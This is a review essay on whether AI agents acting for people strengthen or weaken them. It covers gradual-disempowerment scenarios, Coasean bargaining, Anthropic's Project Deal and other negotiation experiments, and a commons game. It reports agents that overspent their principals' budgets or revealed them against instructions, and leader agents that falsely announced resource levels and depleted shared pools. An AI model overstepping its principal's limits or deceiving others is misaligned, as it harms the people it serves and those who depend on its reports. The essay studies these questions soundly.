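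The argument implies that AI would first strengthen existing power structures, then eventually shift control to systems that no group of people directs. While AI replaces workers, its owners gain at the workers' expense. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would protect today's rich for good. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

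### Critch's chain of companies

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) imagines how this could happen in business. Companies buy software that helps managers make decisions, and it works so well that managers let it run their departments. Firms that automate less fall behind. The automated firms find it quicker to deal with one another, and together they come to supply everything they need, from raw materials to construction and electricity. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so regulators and courts find no harm to act on. By the time people realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them.

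Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up instead of falling behind. Both versions end the same way because competition rewards faster production, no matter who carries out each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Correcting one company or one AI system would therefore not be enough, so he recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as improving the agents.

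It is less clear that obedient agents would produce this ending. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives come from training, are opaque, and only roughly amount to maximising production. Software that faithfully served shareholders would pay them dividends and stop expanding when they asked.

A defender of the story can answer that growth favours the companies that pay out least. A company that earns 10% a year and reinvests everything grows to 17 times its original size in thirty years, while one that pays half its earnings to shareholders grows to only 4.3 times. Even with perfectly obedient agents, companies that give people little now would then own more and more of the economy. Their shareholders could still decide to spend the money later, though. The chain would serve no one only if shareholders also lost the ability to redirect it, which happens in the story because the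 facilities are well defended and meet people's basic needs. If shareholders kept that ability, the chain would serve them, and people without shares would depend on shareholders' generosity or on taxation.

### Premises and objections

One of several factual claims in the pessimistic argument is that states and companies treat people well largely because they need them. The rentier states support this, but Norway has large oil revenues and has remained a democracy. Its democratic institutions were in place before the oil money arrived, which suggests that established institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. However, Norway is not a clean test, because it still taxes its citizens heavily and so still depends on them for revenue.

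Another factual premise is that AI will replace people rather than make them more productive. So far the economy as a whole shows little sign of this. In a note on *The Economics of Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, Imas remarks that AI agents' abilities have grown exponentially while the broader economy seems almost unchanged. The essay's explanation is that transformation depends on how well agents work together in organisations as well as on their individual skills. On that view, the lack of change so far is weak evidence of what will happen once coordination improves.

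*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could halt that progress before institutions stopped needing people. This objection weakens the claim that this outcome is likely, but a pause would not help for long if the same incentives returned.

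AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* (2024) reviews the argument that competition could force outcomes nobody wants, and raises objections to it. It identifies no case in which such competition has led to anything as bad as human extinction, and notes that AI could also reduce destructive competition. In an arms race, for example, better information about who is ahead can remove the reason to race.

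Disempowerment is also hard to define. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so more automation alone does not qualify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that disempowerment still lacks a formal framework even for military systems alone, and that people might not detect their loss of influence until they had already given up control. Ordinary people already have limited influence over companies and governments. A majority of voters usually cannot get a particular data centre shut down, for example, so the relevant question is whether delegation reduces their influence further.

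Perhaps the most direct reply to the pessimists is that faithful agents that understood the danger could warn the people they work for and help them organise a response. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list AI delegates that represent people's interests among their remedies. But a warning does not remove competitive pressure, since a company that slows down alone still loses business. And the most capable agents may work for companies and governments rather than households.

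*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that the process would begin before any agent acted alone. People would first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams did better work but their output reflected human values less well, important work would gradually move away from those values even while people were still involved in it.

### The case that agents strengthen ordinary people

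The optimistic argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who observed that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their conflict by a private deal if bargaining took little money or effort. It rarely does, because the neighbours have to find one another, agree on what they want, negotiate and then enforce the result. Economists call the money and effort this takes transaction costs. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that AI agents could nearly eliminate them. Obadia (2026) builds a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA on the same expectation.

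Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a delivery truck approaching a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent charges more for diesel fumes, and the truck's agent pays or takes another route. Similarly, 10,000 residents' agents could instantly form a coalition and set a single price for accepting a factory's emissions. Large companies can already afford lawyers and negotiators, so making it cheaper to organise should help scattered individuals most.

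*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, gives more specific reasons to expect a shift towards consumers. Most people buy a home about once a decade, while the professionals on the other side handle sales daily. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give a first-time buyer the bargaining skill of a frequent one. Agents could also pick the phone contract that fits a customer's actual use, so companies would lose the money they make from customers who choose badly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that agents could spot grievances that many users share and coordinate complaints or a joint move to another service.

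Some of the money that agents save their users would come from other customers rather than from companies. In notes published in *The economics of agents* (Cowen, 2026), the entrepreneur Patrick Collison points out that people who forget to cancel subscriptions currently subsidise those who remember. If agents cancelled every unused subscription, companies might raise the price for the remaining subscribers. Collison expects people to become somewhat more rational in their dealings with companies, but is unsure who would gain or lose across the economy.

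### A factory and a thousand residents

Suppose a factory gains $8,000 by polluting, and each of 1,000 residents loses $20. The residents together lose $12,000 more than the factory gains, so everyone could be better off if they paid it to stop. If negotiating costs each resident $30, they would spend $30,000 to save $12,000, so they make no deal. If agents cut the cost to $0.10 each, or $100 in total, a deal leaves $11,900 to share.

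Who pays depends on who holds the legal right. If the factory is entitled to pollute, the residents must pay it at least the $8,000 it would give up. If the two sides split the remaining gain evenly, the residents pay $13,950 in total, or $13.95 each plus the ten cents. The table compares each outcome with clean air and no payments.

| Who holds the right, and cost of bargaining | Factory | Each resident | Everyone together |
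|---|---|---|---|
| Factory, $30 per resident | +$8,000 | −$20.00 | −$12,000 |
| Factory, $0.10 per resident | +$13,950 | −$14.05 | −$100 |
| Residents, at either cost | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the residents hold the right, there is nothing to negotiate, because the factory would have to pay them $20,000 for something worth $8,000 to it. In both of the last two rows, the air is clean and almost nothing is wasted, but the residents are $14,050 better off in total when they hold the right.

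Agents therefore make the deal efficient but don't change who held the right to pollute to begin with. They also make that right more valuable, since it used to bring the factory $8,000 and now brings in $13,950. Rights that ordinary people hold can gain value in the same way. If polluting were worth $30,000 to the factory and the residents held the right, agents could arrange a payment of $25 to each resident, which would leave each about $5 better off and the factory $5,000 better off. Whether easier bargaining narrows or widens the wealth gap depends largely on who owns the rights that become tradable.

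Krier accepts this point and calls the initial allocation of rights "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let democratic politics change them. He also acknowledges that wealth affects what people can offer. If each resident in the example could spare only $5, they would raise $5,000, and the factory would refuse and keep polluting even though the harm was unchanged. A poor farmer who urgently needs cash might likewise sell a right cheaply to a rich factory.

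Easier negotiation also doesn't guarantee that residents will cooperate. About 400 residents could buy out the factory for nearly $20 each, but each has a reason to let the others pay. When residents are the sellers, any one of them can hold out for an absurd price. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which residents privately state the lowest payment they would accept and software turns the answers into a single offer at a common price. He argues that members would gain nothing by exaggerating. That is not quite true if everyone must agree, because the member with the highest figure then sets the price for all. Krier also suggests taxing people on the values they claim, which would discourage exaggeration but fall hard on residents who are attached to their homes and short of cash.

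### Companies can organise more cheaply too

Easier coordination can benefit large companies as well as scattered individuals. In Coase's theory, a company does work itself when that costs less than finding and paying outsiders, and it stops growing when managing more activities becomes too cumbersome. Agents that bargain well lower the cost of dealing with outsiders, which favours small companies and individuals. But agents that work well together inside a company make it easier to manage a very large one, and Imas writes that beyond a certain threshold, AI could break this limit on the size of companies. The effect on power therefore depends on whether the cost of dealing with outsiders falls faster than the cost of managing a large company. The optimists mostly discuss the cost of dealing with outsiders.

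Shahidi and colleagues expect some companies to respond to customers' agents by making prices harder to compare. They recall that economists once wrongly predicted that online shopping would eliminate price differences between sellers. If customers' agents reveal detailed preferences, companies can also charge each customer a price closer to the most that customer would pay. Agents can interfere with one another too. When applying for a job takes almost no effort, employers receive so many tailored applications that they struggle to find the right candidate. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that the net effect on welfare is an open empirical question, and that greater efficiency does not determine who receives the gains.

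Some of what ordinary people gain by using agents may be lost by other ordinary people. AI Impacts describes a market in which shoppers don't compare prices closely, so a company can treat its workers better than it has to. If shopping agents always find the lowest price, that company either loses customers or treats its workers worse. Shoppers gain a few cents each, and many of them are also workers.

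### Terms that nobody authorised

In *Who governs the swarm?* (2026), the physicist Andrea Baronchelli identifies a problem that better bargaining does not solve. He starts from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes's view that an agreement made by an authorised representative binds the person who gave the authority. By that standard, every purchase in the tomato market from the first section is legitimate, because the restaurant owner told the agent to buy. But nobody authorised the rule that restaurants bear the loss on spoiled tomatoes, and an owner who objects to it has nobody to appeal to. Similarly, sellers whose pricing software keeps prices high may never have agreed to keep them high.

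The restaurants' agents could try a Coasean solution by jointly offering suppliers money to change the rule. However, competition law in many countries restricts such joint action by rival buyers. The suppliers would also expect compensation for giving up their advantage. A convention can thus work like the factory's right to pollute, even though no legislature or court granted it.

Baronchelli thinks the most likely outcome is that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers to divide powers among several institutions rather than give them to a single sovereign, as Hobbes proposed to prevent disorder. In financial markets, for example, an exchange writes trading rules, a regulator can overrule it, and courts hear claims for damages. He would judge any arrangement by whether a person harmed by an outcome that many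 agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

Others have proposed ways to write the rules in advance. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that an agent economy is forming without a plan and with few barriers between it and the human economy. It proposes, among other things, auctions that allocate resources fairly and "mission economies", in which agents coordinate around shared goals. Critch supports a 2019 proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in regulation, in which regulators compete to find good rules and so keep up with the technology. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) still lists the institutions that such markets need as an open question for economists.

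Any of these bodies would itself hold power. If the largest platforms supplied most of a body's experts and data, it could turn those platforms' current advantages into formal rules. A body that restaurants and suppliers both helped to choose could change the spoilage rule without making the restaurants pay to escape it.

### Agents and democratic institutions

Because bargaining starts from existing rights, much of the optimistic case depends on whether citizens can change those rights through politics. Krier thinks agents could help with this too. Each citizen's agent would learn the citizen's views, discuss policy with millions of other agents, and pass votes on particular subjects to people the citizen trusts. Votes on a community's shared values would count equally, regardless of the voter's wealth. Agents could also audit public spending and look for signs of corruption.

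Krier raises an argument he attributes to the economist Daron Acemoglu, that those who hold political power cannot credibly promise not to abuse it later because no outside authority can enforce a contract against the state. Krier hopes that public records of agents' negotiations would help deter abuse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help the state more. It could predict and prevent protests and replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to advise on laws and draft them.

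*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how citizens could lose control while keeping the vote. Public outrage over selected issues makes human debate look inefficient, so governments delegate more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at governing and become less able to challenge the decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. The paper proposes this mechanism but does not measure its strength.

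Voting agents would create risks of their own. If one company supplied most of them, a single update could shift millions of votes. Politicians would also learn less from the messages they receive, just as employers learn less from AI-written job applications. Ten thousand letters once showed that ten thousand people cared enough to write, but agents could send as many about an issue that the people they represent had barely noticed. People also form some of their political views by arguing with others, and an agent that only reports existing preferences would skip that process. Kulveit and colleagues add that more direct democracy might not be safer, because manipulating public opinion would then have more influence on the state.

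Agents seem most likely to help democracy where citizens already have a right but lack the time to use it, such as objecting to a planning decision or checking how a council spends its money. They offer much less protection against a government that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation.

### What data could separate the two arguments

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how far delegation has gone, but all of them could rise whether delegation weakens or strengthens ordinary people. For example, unsupervised AI spending includes purchases by agents that save a household hundreds of dollars a year as well as purchases by agents that overpay.

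Wages could also be a misleading measure. Kulveit and colleagues adapt an illustration from economic simulations in which wages grow while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones. Rising wages are therefore compatible with both arguments. Labour's share of national income is more informative, because a lasting fall from around 60% would mean that the economy was becoming less dependent on workers.

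The optimistic argument's clearest predictions are about consumers. As agents spread, companies should earn less from forgotten subscriptions, overpriced add-on insurance and badly chosen phone contracts, without recovering the money through other charges. Researchers could test this by comparing customers who receive an agent with similar customers who don't, though they would also need to check whether those without one end up paying more.

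Researchers would have to study changes in rules to learn whether agents give people power as well as savings. They could count how often groups of residents, workers or small businesses used agents to win a change in a law, a standard contract or a convention like the spoilage rule. If people only got better prices under unchanged rules, agents would have made them richer without changing who has control. Researchers could also check whether governments that come to rely less on wage taxes become less responsive to voters, although the many other differences between countries would make the comparison difficult.

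The premise that those who hold back from delegating lose out to competitors is easier to test. Some companies will probably return hiring or purchasing decisions from agents to people, perhaps after a scandal or a court ruling. If they keep their customers and profits, delegation is reversible and the pessimistic argument loses a premise it needs. If they consistently lose business to rivals, the pressure that Kulveit and Critch describe is real. Such studies would need separate results for owners, workers and customers, because *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that a single measure of human influence does not show how that influence is divided among people.

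## Experiments in which agents bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which people's agents bargained over real belongings. Some people were randomly given better agents than others, so comparing their deals was a fair test of how much an agent's quality matters. Other researchers have run simulations without human principals, or had people write their own agents' instructions. Better agents usually get better deals for their principals, but these experiments do not test whether people who start out richer end up with better agents.

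### A market with two grades of agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran the market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco in December 2025. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. Afterwards the participants met and handed over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

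The agents traded the same belongings in four parallel markets. In two of them, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know how the markets differed or which one would decide who got what. The deciding market was all-Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

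In the mixed markets, participants made about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. The researchers compared each person's results under the two models, so differences in what people owned or wanted cannot explain the gap. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand such experiments.

Opus also got better prices. For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less than a buyer with Haiku. The median price across the four markets was $12 and the mean about $20. In one case Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

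Participants in the market that counted made an average of 5.4 deals each, half of them as sellers. At that rate, having Haiku instead of Opus would cost a person about $14 in worse prices, a seventh of the $100 budget, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make. The estimate is rough, partly because the agents chose their own trading partners, so some of Opus's advantage may have come from finding keen buyers rather than from haggling.

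### Losses that people did not notice

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku. If the model had no effect on preferences, a split at least that uneven would still occur about a third of the time.

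Someone whose agent sells a lamp for $15 doesn't find out that a better agent would have got $18. Participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, but ordinary customers could not make that comparison. People normally leave a bad service because they notice it is bad, so competition between providers may do little to close a gap that customers cannot see.

### Why telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference

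Some participants wanted their agents to start with very low offers, and others wanted their colleagues to think of them as nice. Anthropic found no significant benefit from asking an agent to bargain aggressively. Items from aggressive sellers went for about $6 more, but those sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Accounting for this reduced the difference to about $1, which could easily be chance. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, which could also be chance.

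The agents did not simply ignore their instructions. When one participant asked for the manner of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent wrote its offers that way. A likelier explanation is that an order to bargain hard changes an agent's tone and opening offer but does not help it judge how far the other side will go. The other agent also has its own limits and need not give way to a tougher tone.

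The evidence on instructions is weaker than the evidence on models. Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked their agents to be aggressive may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimate for buyers also has a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction, so the true saving could be as large as the one from a better model.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled follow-up. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded to find them one they would enjoy. The researchers then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did.

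All the participants in Project Deal were volunteers from one AI company, trading used goods with colleagues. They might have watched their agents more closely, or instructed them more carefully, if a salary or a house had been at stake. They also had equal budgets, and the better model was assigned at random. The experiment therefore created inequality among people who started out equal, and could not show whether agents widen existing inequality.

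### Unequal agents bargaining over phones, cars and houses

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated larger purchases by pairing nine language models as buyers and sellers of electronic devices, motor vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

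To measure how much people lose when a weak agent bargains for them, the researchers paired a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with itself and with three weaker models. The table covers the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount on the retail price | Amount paid, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
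| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Buyers who used either of the two weakest agents overpaid by about 2%, or $600 on a $30,000 car. Sellers with weak agents lost much more. Zhu and colleagues describe these losses as lost profit, but the percentages compare the prices paid, so the effect on profit is larger. If an item costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $20 to $6.

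The retail price probably explains why weak buyers lose less. Two strong agents settle only 6% below it, so even a buyer who pays the full price without haggling is not much worse off. A seller has no similar protection until the price falls to the wholesale cost. The used goods in Project Deal had no official retail price, and weaker buyers there lost about 12% of the mean price. Published prices may protect people with weak agents, at least when they are buying.

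Buyers' losses in the simulation were small, but Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), an account of the research, warns that suppliers with few resources could lose millions as big companies automate their purchasing. Big companies often find it too expensive to negotiate with every small supplier. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* points out that automation removes this obstacle, and that an agent's gains and systematic errors then repeat across all those deals. A vegetable grower who once sold at a standard price might have to bargain with a restaurant chain's agent over every delivery.

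GPT-3.5 is about two years older than DeepSeek-R1, so the largest losses in the table come from a wider gap between models than most people would face. But the researchers also compared six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The deals improved steadily with the model's size, both when it was buying and when it was selling.

### Agents that broke their principals' limits

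Some agents agreed to deals that their instructions forbade. Qwen2.5 7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. In one negotiation, a buyer had $500 to spend on an iPhone that typically sells for $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought it.

These errors could hurt poor principals most. Agents exceeded the budget only when it was below the retail price. Weak buyer agents with low budgets were also especially likely to haggle until the 30-round limit without accepting or walking away. If an agent spends money a household does not have, the household may face overdraft charges or miss another payment, so the harm can exceed the amount overspent.

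Other errors hurt principals with large budgets. Many of their agents told the seller how much they had, although they were instructed to reveal it only if necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price within their limit. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Part of that difference arises because buyers with little money can only complete deals at low prices. That doesn't explain the overpayments, which show that a careless agent can take away a rich principal's advantage.

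### Whether differences between people survive delegation

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, tested whether people get similar deals when they all use the same model. In an experimental market, people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them, and the researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' results varied at least as much as those of the human negotiators, and probably more. When the researchers matched each agent with different opponents, its results depended on who had written its instructions, often more than on the information or code that the agents shared.

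The researchers call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". They found that it varied considerably between people and that individual characteristics predicted the differences. In the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), they suggest that an economy of agents inherits human differences and may amplify them. A wider spread of results reinforces existing inequality only if the people who are already well off are also the ones who instruct agents well. A skilled negotiator who writes poor instructions could lose their advantage over someone who hates haggling but explains things clearly.

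Anthropic acknowledges that this finding is in some tension with the weak effect of instructions in Project Deal. How the agents got their instructions may partly explain the difference. People wrote their own instructions in *Agentic Interactions*, while in Project Deal Claude interviewed everyone and asked follow-up questions, so even a participant who would have written a vague instruction had to name prices and preferences. If so, a good interview could reduce the advantage of people who write good instructions.

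Agents can still misjudge what their principals want after interviewing them. In Project Swap, participants ranked ten books, and researchers compared each person's ranking with the one their agent made after a five-minute chat. Agents agreed with their principals about which of two books ranked higher for 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, not because they traded badly. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned.

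People can also keep part of the work for themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of help: an adviser proposes a deal and the person decides, a coach comments on the person's own proposal, and a delegate decides alone. An adviser would have given the snowboard's owner a chance to refuse. But approving every deal takes time, and the owner still would not have learned that a stronger model could have got a better price. According to the paper, few experiments have so far studied such help in groups, where one person's use of AI changes what everyone else can gain.

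### People, language models and a purpose-built program

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared human bargainers with two kinds of software. They recruited 216 people to play a trading game for real money in groups of three. Each player began with ten chips of each colour. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. The value of every other colour varied by player, from 10 cents to $1, and players knew only their own values. They took turns proposing trades, such as four green chips for four blue ones.

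The researchers then replayed the same games with language models and with a Bayesian agent, a program they had written. The program keeps a list of the values that the other players might place on the chips and updates it after every decision. Suppose another player refuses to give up four blue chips for four green ones worth $2 in total. The program is built on the assumption that players accept any trade that benefits them, so it discards all values below 50 cents for that player's blue chips. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

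In the version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain, and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Across all versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro between 42% and 45%.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in very different ways. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, even to anonymous strangers. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other language models readily accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

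A generous agent does little harm to the person it represents when everyone else's agent is equally generous, but it could give away most of the gains to a program that always asks for more. Qian and colleagues raise this danger but did not test it, because they never mixed people, language models and Bayesian agents in one game. They also report total gains, which do not show how evenly the players shared them. The language models they tested date from May 2024, and newer ones may concede less.

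The Bayesian agents' success suggests that inequality could come from access to specialized agents as well as from access to a better general model. The researchers had to design these agents around the exact rules of this game. A company that makes the same kind of deal thousands of times could justify the expense of building such a program. A family buying a house could not, so it would depend on a general-purpose agent or on a service that spreads the cost over many customers.

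### Which sellers an agent considers

Bargaining skill doesn't help a seller whom the buyer's agent never contacts. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, that also includes the search for a trading partner. In its larger version, agents for 100 customers look for Mexican food among 300 restaurants, each with its own agent. A customer benefits only if the order includes every requested dish and the restaurant has every requested amenity, such as parking. A customer who pays $10 for a meal they value at $24 gains $14 if both conditions are met and loses $10 otherwise.

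The results partly support the optimists, who expect agents to make it easy to find and question trading partners. When the agents received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models still did better than a customer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without knowing its amenities. They did so by asking the restaurants questions.

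When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the restaurants on a long list. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over good offers.

This last bias would shift money between businesses even if their products and prices were the same. A restaurant whose owner answers messages between shifts would lose customers to one whose agent replies within a second. Developers could avoid this by designing agents that wait a few minutes and compare all the offers, or markets that deliver all offers at once.

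The wording of an offer may also matter. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between products, research papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by language models. The models favoured the AI-written descriptions more often than human judges did. A seller who writes their own descriptions could therefore lose sales to a rival who offers an identical product with an AI-written description. Sellers with access to even a basic chatbot can easily avoid this by having it rewrite their descriptions, so the disadvantage would fall mainly on people who have no access to AI or prefer not to use it.

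### What would happen if every agent improved

Project Deal and the simulated negotiations show that a better agent gets more for its principal. Neither tested whether this widens the gap between rich and poor, because Anthropic assigned its models at random and the simulated buyers and sellers had no human principals. Zhu and colleagues suggest that access to stronger models could reinforce economic disparities. That would follow if richer people had those models, but by the same reasoning, the gap would narrow if poorer people had them.

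Better models will not automatically remove the difference, because haggling over a price depends on relative skill. If both sides' agents improve equally, the weaker one may lose as much as before. Some evidence suggests that the gap shrinks as weak models catch up, since Qwen2.5 14B overpaid by about half as much as the 7B version against the same strong seller. But Haiku 4.5 is far more capable than either, and the people it represented still lost more than a tenth of the mean price. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly. Repeating Project Deal with the strongest and smallest models of each new generation would be a better test of whether the gap is shrinking.

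As agents improve, they should gain most from avoiding simple mistakes, such as exceeding a budget or revealing it. Skill can also achieve only so much in a single deal. A buyer's agent that knows the going price, keeps to its budget and recognises a bluff gives even a very skilled seller little to exploit. Once most agents reach that level, paying for a better one would bring a much smaller advantage.

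The principals' own circumstances might then matter more. In the bargaining experiments from the first section, patient principals got only part of the advantage that standard theory predicts. If agents bargained as the theory predicts, patient principals would get all of it, and someone who urgently needs cash would get a worse deal than today, even with an agent as good as everyone else's.

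## Simulated economies and shared resources run by agents

In the bargaining experiments, a better agent won its principal a few dollars per deal, but no agent had authority over another. Other researchers have built simulations in which one agent controls something the rest need, or in which agents earn, spend and save for weeks. Inequality between the agents often grew or stayed high. Power may have caused this, but it may also have happened because the agents ignored options they had or because the rules gave them few.

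### A shared pool with a boss or a king

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) introduces SovSim, a simulation in which four agents draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, an agent may take up to $30, in steps of $3. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. Otherwise, it doubles, up to $120. An agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Taking another $3 therefore earns the taker $1 but costs all four agents, including the taker, 75 cents each, so the taker gains 25 cents and the group loses $2.

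Suppose each agent takes $15. That leaves $60, which doubles to $120, and each agent earns $5 + $15 = $20. The group can repeat this every round. Suppose instead that one agent is a king, who moves last and may take everything that is left. The other three, called peasants, take $15 each and leave $75. If the king takes $72, only $3 remains and the pool collapses. Each peasant earns $5.75 and the king earns $24.75, which is $4.75 more than in the sustainable round, but the king gives up the chance to earn about $20 in every later round.

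Borah compared a game between equals with three unequal games. In the table, survival is the share of runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds, and each fall is relative to the same model's result in the equal game.

| Game | What the leader can do | Average fall in survival, six main models | Average fall, all eleven models | GPT-4o runs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | No leader | – | – | 5 of 5 |
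| Boss | Moves last, takes up to $30 | 53% | 35% | 5 of 5 |
| King | Moves last, takes any amount left | 77% | 73% | 5 of 5 |
| King with announcements | Also announces the size of the pool, truthfully or not | 87% | 87% | 3 of 5 |

In games among equals, ten of the eleven models sustained the pool in every run. In the unequal games, the pool lasted longest with the models whose leaders took least. Across the eleven models, the correlation between the share of the remaining pool that the leader took and the number of rounds survived was −0.86. This is partly arithmetic, because a leader who takes almost everything in the first round ends the game immediately.

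Comparing the boss and king games gives better evidence about power, since they differ only in the $30 limit. When GPT-5 played every role, the pool lasted all twelve rounds under a boss and an average of 3.8 rounds under a king. The role names seem to matter little. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with "Agent D" and "Agent A", GPT-4o-mini still ruined the pool in all five runs and GPT-4o still preserved it.

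### Leaders who took more and ended up poorer

The king usually got the largest share of a much smaller total. With GPT-4o-mini, the group's earnings fell from $1,032 among equals to $42 under a king, and the Gini coefficient rose from almost 0 to 0.35. The king in the example earned about $25, a tenth of the $258 that the average agent earned among equals, so the wider gap hardly entrenched the leader. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the result, since GPT-4o-mini picked a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test.

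GPT-5 produced more durable inequality when its leader was only a boss. The boss took about $30 in each round and the workers about $9 each, for a total of $57, just under the sustainable limit of $60. Under the payoff rule, the boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75. Because the workers held back, the boss could take more without exhausting the pool, which survived every run. This resembles a lasting power structure more than the ruined pools do, although the gap was modest, with a Gini coefficient of 0.06.

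GPT-4o was an exception among the main models, as its pool survived under both boss and king. Its king took around $15 or $20 a round until the last round, when it took about $75 because no later rounds depended on the pool. Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of the five additional models, also preserved the pool under both kinds of leader.

Kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 94% of rounds across the six main models. Their instructions allowed false figures, so this is weak evidence that the models would deceive unprompted. The announcements did not detectably reduce how long the pool lasted compared with the ordinary king game, but they shifted earnings towards the king. With Grok 4.1, the peasants took nothing and the king took the entire $120 in the first round, which gave a Gini coefficient of 0.75, the highest possible among four agents.

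Borah based the game on an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. The 19 human kings in that experiment took $18.16 on average, compared with $17.40 for GPT-4o and $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini in the first round of Borah's game. The people played only once, so they had no future rounds to protect by taking less, which makes GPT-4o-mini's behaviour look even less like theirs.

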